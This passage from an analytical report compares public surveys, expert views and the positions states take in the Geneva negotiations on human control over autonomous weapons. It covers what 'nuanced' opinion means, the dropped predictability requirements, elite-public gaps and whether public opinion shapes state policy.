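The 2017 letter shows that some founders were willing to ask for limits on a technology their companies might have sold, but they were a small and prominent group. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few technology leaders and well-known scientists dominate the public debate about AI, while most researchers go unheard.

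### Lawyers, ethicists and diplomats

The views of lawyers and ethicists are easiest to find in their published arguments, which range from Sparrow's case for a ban to Simpson and Müller's reply. These arguments don't show how many people hold each view. Counting articles would not help much, because a lawyer who thinks existing law is adequate has less reason to write one. Some leading authors, such as Moyes and Horowitz, also have a professional stake in the debate.

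*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 current and former officials, officers and other specialists in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute. About 30 of the respondents (28 per cent) named diplomacy as an area of expertise. The survey opened on 30 April 2026, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, so the respondents had already seen the military use AI on a large scale in Iran.

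IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 96 per cent of respondents wanted humans, not AI, to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. More than a third found the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", a rating nobody gave to any other risk in the question. Norms can be voluntary, so these respondents did not necessarily want a treaty.

The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave mixed answers on autonomous weapons. One wrote that the United States should support a ban on those that target people. But the group as a whole did not reject U.S. funding for the weapons. When asked to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies, they gave autonomous weapons roughly as much as biotechnology or quantum technology.

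Thirty Americans with diplomatic experience cannot represent the delegates in Geneva, who come from many countries and speak on their governments' instructions. A delegate may privately favour a stricter rule and still have to block it. The transcripts record governments' positions, so finding out what the delegates themselves think would require an anonymous survey.

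## Public, expert and diplomatic positions compared

No one has yet surveyed the delegates anonymously, so we can only compare what individuals tell researchers in private with what governments say officially. It is also hard to test the claim that ordinary people hold more nuanced views than states express in negotiations, because "nuanced" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "nuanced"

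A view may be nuanced because it depends on circumstances. For example, someone might accept an autonomous weapon only if it endangers fewer civilians than a human pilot would. To test whether people think this way, researchers have to randomly vary one relevant fact and check whether this changes people's answers more than varying an irrelevant detail, such as the weapon's name.

A view may also be nuanced in distinguishing between kinds of weapon. Someone might accept a ship's gun that fires at missiles but not an aircraft that hunts for soldiers. Researchers can detect such distinctions only by asking about several weapons that differ in one respect at a time, such as the type of target, the search area or whether an operator can call off the attack.

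Finally, a view may be nuanced in the sense that its parts are consistent. Someone who says that machines must never decide to kill, but then lets a drone choose whom to bomb, either has an unstated reason or hasn't thought it through. Testing consistency requires asking the same people several linked questions, letting them explain their answers, and ideally repeating the questions some weeks later.

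A view can be nuanced in one sense but not in another. For example, someone might reject every weapon that kills people without a human decision, whatever its error rate. That view is consistent and distinguishes people from objects, but it doesn't depend on circumstances. Someone who changes sides with each new scenario may not have a consistent view.

The evidence for governments' positions consists of statements, votes, draft texts and their own weapons policies. The United States opposed international rules resembling its own policy. A government that does this may simply want to stay free to change its policy.

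### What people choose and how they explain it

In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) conclude that the Australian public's views on human control are more complex than those in academic and international debates. In 2023 they asked 1,980 Australians to improve the designs of two military systems on a limited budget, so paying for one feature meant giving up others.

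Before the design tasks, participants answered a direct question about technology that can detect and strike a target. Fifty-four per cent supported developing it, 25 per cent opposed it unless it was better at the job than humans, 8 per cent opposed it even then, and 13 per cent did not know. Better technology might therefore meet the condition set by about three quarters of the opponents.

One system was a submarine that blew up underwater mines without human permission when its confidence that it had found one reached 99 per cent. Thirty-one per cent of participants left it fully autonomous, 61 per cent required human permission when its confidence was lower, and only 7 per cent required permission every time. The other system was a drone that could drop bombs. Twenty-eight per cent of participants paid for a human to assist its decisions, while 40 per cent paid for video recordings of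 the bombings.

Some participants explicitly distinguished between the drone and the submarine. One wrote that because the drone would carry bombs over populated areas, "you must have a human in the loop". Another was not very worried about the submarine making a wrong decision deep underwater. We can't learn much from comparing the percentages, though, because the two tasks offered different features and worked in different ways.

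The study also allows a rough test of whether participants' choices matched their stated views. In the largest group, 58 per cent of the sample, nobody spent any of their budget on human help with the drone's decisions, yet 30 per cent of this group had said they opposed autonomous targeting. They made up about half of all opponents, and including the other groups' figures implies that roughly two thirds of opponents left the drone to make its own decisions. Their choices may still have been consistent with their views. The researchers had told them that the drone struck its intended target 98 per cent of the time, which may have satisfied those who only wanted it to be better than a human. The budget also covered only about a quarter of the options, so some people may have wanted human help but preferred to spend the budget on something else.

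Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did not systematically analyse diplomats' statements, so their study is better evidence about public opinion than about how it differs from diplomats' positions. They mention a 2019 paper in which Australia told the Geneva talks that people also exert control through legal reviews, testing and training. That account of human control is more detailed than participants could express by choosing whether to buy human assistance for a drone.

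Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with 20 people in the United Kingdom for *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*. Participants were comfortable with AI that analyses data, warns of missiles or helps with bomb disposal. They generally wanted a human to make the final decision, and someone to be accountable for it. One imagined a strike on what turned out to be a school and asked, "is it the programmer who is responsible for that?" Many had misconceptions about what armies already use, and some could not tell whether a system was real or came from a film.

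Pekarev (2023), in *Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems*, reports on six Estonian groups, 53 people in total, who watched a video of an armed ground robot. They agreed that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and that a commander who orders a mission should answer for unlawful killings. When asked about defending Estonia, 22 answers favoured machines and nine favoured soldiers, which is compatible with those views because a human was controlling the robot in the video. Asked which they would rather face as an enemy, participants split almost evenly, with 17 answers for soldiers and 16 for machines.

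When Pekarev asked whether states should ban such robots, seven answers favoured a ban, 13 favoured further development and 26 took no position. One participant suggested asking experts, "not people from the street". The groups are too small to show how common any opinion is, but they show that people who want human control may still want their army to have robots.

All three studies had links to the armed forces or defence research. The Australian government funded the first through a defence research centre, Pekarev is an Estonian officer, and one of Hadlington's co-authors works at a British defence laboratory. These links are a reason to look closely at the options and examples participants were given, but not to dismiss their answers.

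The British and Estonian groups talked for only one or two hours and did not hear from opposing experts. A citizens' panel would be a better test of considered opinion, because a cross-section of the public would spend several days questioning soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners before making recommendations. No such panel seems to have been held on human control of weapons.

Longer discussion might well change people's answers. After discussing the values involved, two panels of people working in military operations, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry changed their views on which uses of an autonomous weapon were acceptable. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, call for closer examination of the methods for informing decision-makers about public views, since the Martens Clause gives the public a say.

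### Six points of comparison

In the table, "unknown" means surveys or official statements give no clear answer. The states column describes the main positions and agreed texts, which may not match any one government's view.

| | Publics | Experts | Negotiating states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban or regulate** | 73% in ten European countries wanted a ban in 2019; preference between a ban and regulation unknown | Many AI researchers opposed work on the weapons in 2019; preference between a ban and regulation unknown | About 100 want binding rules, mostly a mix of bans and regulation |
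| **Tolerance of error** | Most Americans chose an autonomous drone if it was less likely than a human pilot to hit civilians | American officers trusted precise systems more; AI researchers' views unknown | No maximum error rate; requirements for predictability and reliability cut |
| **Accountability** | People want it, but it had little effect on Americans' choice of weapon | Australian cadets ranked it below accuracy and safety; scholars disagree about whether there is a gap | Humans remain responsible; how to ensure this is unsettled |
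| **Weapons aimed at people** | Support for a separate ban unknown | Unknown, apart from individual views | Some delegations want a ban; the July 2026 draft had none |
| **Use by an enemy** | American support rose when other countries would develop the weapons first | American officers' trust did not depend on which other country had the technology | Several states doubt the value of a treaty without the major military powers |
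| **Form of human control** | Most Americans preferred a human pilot at equal risk; views on timing and recall mostly unknown | American officers trusted shared control most; scholars disagree about timing | "Control and human judgment"; states disagree about timing |

The gap on weapons aimed at people is especially unfortunate because the ICRC considers banning these weapons essential. Most people who object to machines killing would presumably support a ban, but might make an exception for a weapon that defends a base against attacking soldiers.

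In a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked experts whether researchers in their own country should develop lethal autonomous weapons for its military. The answers don't fully show what experts think of a ban, because a computer scientist could oppose that work and still prefer regulation to a treaty ban, or support it at home and want strict rules for everyone.

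The public, experts and diplomats agree more on the principle of human control than on the form it should take. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the demand to keep all weapons under human control has gained ground across the spectrum of opinion. But Holland Michel points out that human control can mean anything from a person with a hand on the trigger to an engineer writing code.

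Experts have ideas about what to measure when assessing meaningful human control. Professor Gopal Ramchurn told a UK parliamentary committee that it involves reaction time, complacency and learning from experience. Pollsters rarely ask the public how many seconds an operator should have to react, or what should happen when operators get used to agreeing with the machine.

### Does the draft ignore what the public cares about most?

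In the 2022 drone experiment, a lower risk to civilians made Americans far more willing to choose the autonomous drone, yet the Geneva group cut the requirements for predictability and reliability from its text. This contrast in the table seems to support the claim strongly, and it might suggest that ordinary people care whether a weapon works properly and governments do not.

Rain Liivoja, a law professor, writes that the GGE has repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). National policies on military AI also largely avoid the term.

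Many governments wanted the text to include requirements on predictability, traceability and reliability. At a consultation in early 2026, some participants complained that this language was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The July draft included it, and the ICRC (2026) wanted to keep it alongside the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Under the consensus rule, a few governments could remove the requirements even if most wanted them. Their absence from the final text is therefore poor evidence that states in general care less than the public about mistakes.

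It is also unclear whether the public wants predictability as such. Suppose weapon A hits the wrong target in five of every 100 strikes, but only near buses, which its software mistakes for army trucks. Weapon B hits the wrong target in two of every 100 strikes, and nobody can predict when. Someone who compares average error rates would choose B. A commander who knows about A's weakness might choose A and avoid most of its errors by keeping it away from roads with buses.

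Participants in the drone experiment read only about average risks, so they could not express a preference for predictable mistakes. "Reliability" can also mean different things. In the Australian study, participants increased the submarine's reliability by buying more batteries. Many wanted it to finish its mission and return home, which has little to do with whether it attacks the right object.

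The governments that resisted the requirements can also reply that the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covers the main risk, and that states disagree about what predictability means. Liivoja's survey of competing conceptions suggests this disagreement is real. But states could have tried to define the term, and they accepted other open-ended words, such as "judgment".

The cuts to the international text matter to people who would accept autonomous weapons only if they made fewer mistakes than humans, because the text now gives them less assurance that anyone has checked whether a weapon meets that condition. But this gap between the condition some people set and what all the states could agree on doesn't show that the public has thought about reliability more carefully than diplomats have.

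### The case for the claim

Reasons affect people's answers. In the experiments and the Australian study, many people accepted more autonomy when it would protect civilians or when nobody was likely to be nearby. By contrast, the phrase "killer robots" hardly affected Carpenter's respondents.

Public accounts of the negotiations often put governments into two camps. Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, though some may only have been open to negotiating one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames opposition from the United States and Russia in its headline. That is a fair short account of the obstacle to a treaty mandate, but it omits that the two countries wanted different kinds of further talks.

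Blanchard provides better evidence that official statements leave things out. He and a colleague found that policymakers weigh how much new rules should cover, whether the rules should be binding, and whether to seek a complete agreement at once or build one gradually. He says these considerations rarely appear in the multilateral debate because delegates have little time to speak, national discussions are confidential, and negotiators leave some things out on purpose.

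This supports the claim as worded, which is about what states "express". Someone answering an anonymous survey can say they would accept a weapon under certain conditions, whereas a delegate who says so may have made a concession before the other side has offered anything. But Blanchard's research also shows that officials hold more nuanced views than they express, so the contrast may come more from negotiating than from differences in thinking.

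### The case against it

Researchers usually decide which circumstances participants consider. Participants in the drone experiment distinguished between higher and lower risks to civilians because the researchers had told them the risks. The Australians chose among features that engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners had helped to select. Their choices show that people can weigh considerations that someone else lays out, but not that they already held a nuanced view.

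Many people may not have a settled view. The large group of Estonians who took no position on a ban fits Horowitz's warning about "non-attitudes". Admitting uncertainty can be a thoughtful response to a difficult question, but it is not a detailed position that diplomats have failed to represent.

Average ratings may also overstate how much people distinguish between uses of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether answers about their six uses fell into two groups, lethal and non-lethal. This explained the answers only marginally better than a single general attitude did. People who approved of one use tended to approve of the others, with fully autonomous lethal force the main exception.

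The Geneva draft is much more detailed than any of the polls, with separate provisions on time, area, type of target and deactivation. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS specifies that a weapon can still count as a LAWS even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets or it can be used without killing anyone. Few people would think of either point unprompted.

A detailed text is not necessarily a nuanced one. Delegates sometimes add words because they disagree, and phrases such as "directly or indirectly" can let each government keep its own interpretation. Comparing a five-minute questionnaire with a text that specialists revised for three years is also unfair, whether the comparison is used to call the public or the diplomats more nuanced. A fair test would give a representative group of citizens and a group of diplomats the same cases, information and time, and let the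 diplomats answer anonymously.

### Gaps between elites and publics

Political scientists have run tests of this kind on other subjects. In a 2022 article, Joshua Kertzer brought together experiments conducted on both ordinary citizens and elites, such as politicians, officials and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) summarises and re-examines his results. Of 162 comparisons, 39 showed a statistically significant difference between the groups' responses. About eight would look significant by chance even if the groups always responded alike. After a correction for this, 19 remained, or 12 per cent of the comparisons.

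Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion in American foreign-policy surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between elite and public support for different policies ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across the surveys, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together and 0 that there was no such relationship. After he adjusted for the groups' demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps to these demographic differences rather than to expertise.

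Guntermann and Lenz confirmed that elites and the public generally respond alike, but found a reason for caution. Only 28 of the experimental treatments clearly affected the public, and only 30 clearly affected elites. If both groups ignore a new fact, their responses will look alike but reveal little about how they think. Among the treatments that clearly affected the public, 43 per cent had a significantly different effect on elites. Among those that clearly affected elites, 63 per cent had a significantly different effect on the public.

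Those higher percentages probably exaggerate the gap. Selecting experiments in which one group showed a large effect also tends to select those in which chance inflated that group's effect. The numbers are also small. The research suggests that elites and the public are unlikely to reason in deeply different ways, but it is weaker evidence of similarity than the 12 per cent figure implies.

In studies of autonomous weapons, American officers and civilians both gave great weight to civilian harm, but West Point cadets were better than civilians at rejecting an algorithm's bad advice. Cadets and civilians might still agree about what the law should require, since the second result measured performance rather than opinion.

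The elites in Kertzer's data also answered as individuals, so the results may not apply to diplomats acting on instructions.

### Has public opinion changed any state's position?

It is hard to name a government that has changed its position on autonomous weapons because of public opinion, though there may be one, since governments rarely explain their reasons fully. Jungherr and colleagues note that their survey measures attitudes but not how officials, armies or campaigners turn them into policy. To show influence, researchers would need evidence that a government changed its position after public pressure, and records or interviews that ruled out other explanations.

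A simple comparison between countries shows little sign that governments' positions closely follow public opinion. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 78 per cent of people in Turkey and 74 per cent in South Korea opposed autonomous weapons, but both governments reportedly resisted binding rules in 2026. In Brazil only 46 per cent were opposed, yet its government was among the seven that proposed treaty negotiations. The poll was eight years old by 2026, and results for single countries had proved unstable. Still, if public opinion largely determined governments' positions, we would expect a closer match.

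The United States turned against the General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2025. The change of president that year is a more likely explanation than public opinion, since more Americans opposed developing the weapons than supported it in 2025.

Horowitz argues that governments and campaigners can also shape public opinion by choosing how to present an issue, because most people know little about foreign policy. A government that wants autonomous weapons could win support by emphasising that they would protect soldiers, then cite that support as a reason to build them.

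Public pressure has affected other uses of AI. Hadlington and colleagues cite bans on facial recognition in parts of the United States, which followed a backlash partly over privacy and consent. But facial recognition can affect voters on their own streets. Most autonomous weapons would be used on people abroad, and politicians have less to fear from voters who dislike a weapon but rarely think about it.

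Public opinion could still restrain governments without changing their stated positions. Pekarev cites research finding that American leaders in wartime have tried to anticipate public reaction to their decisions. If officials expect outrage at a machine that kills without human approval, they may avoid using one, or at least avoid admitting that they have. This could help explain why Admiral Cooper promised more human control during the war in Iran than Pentagon policy required.
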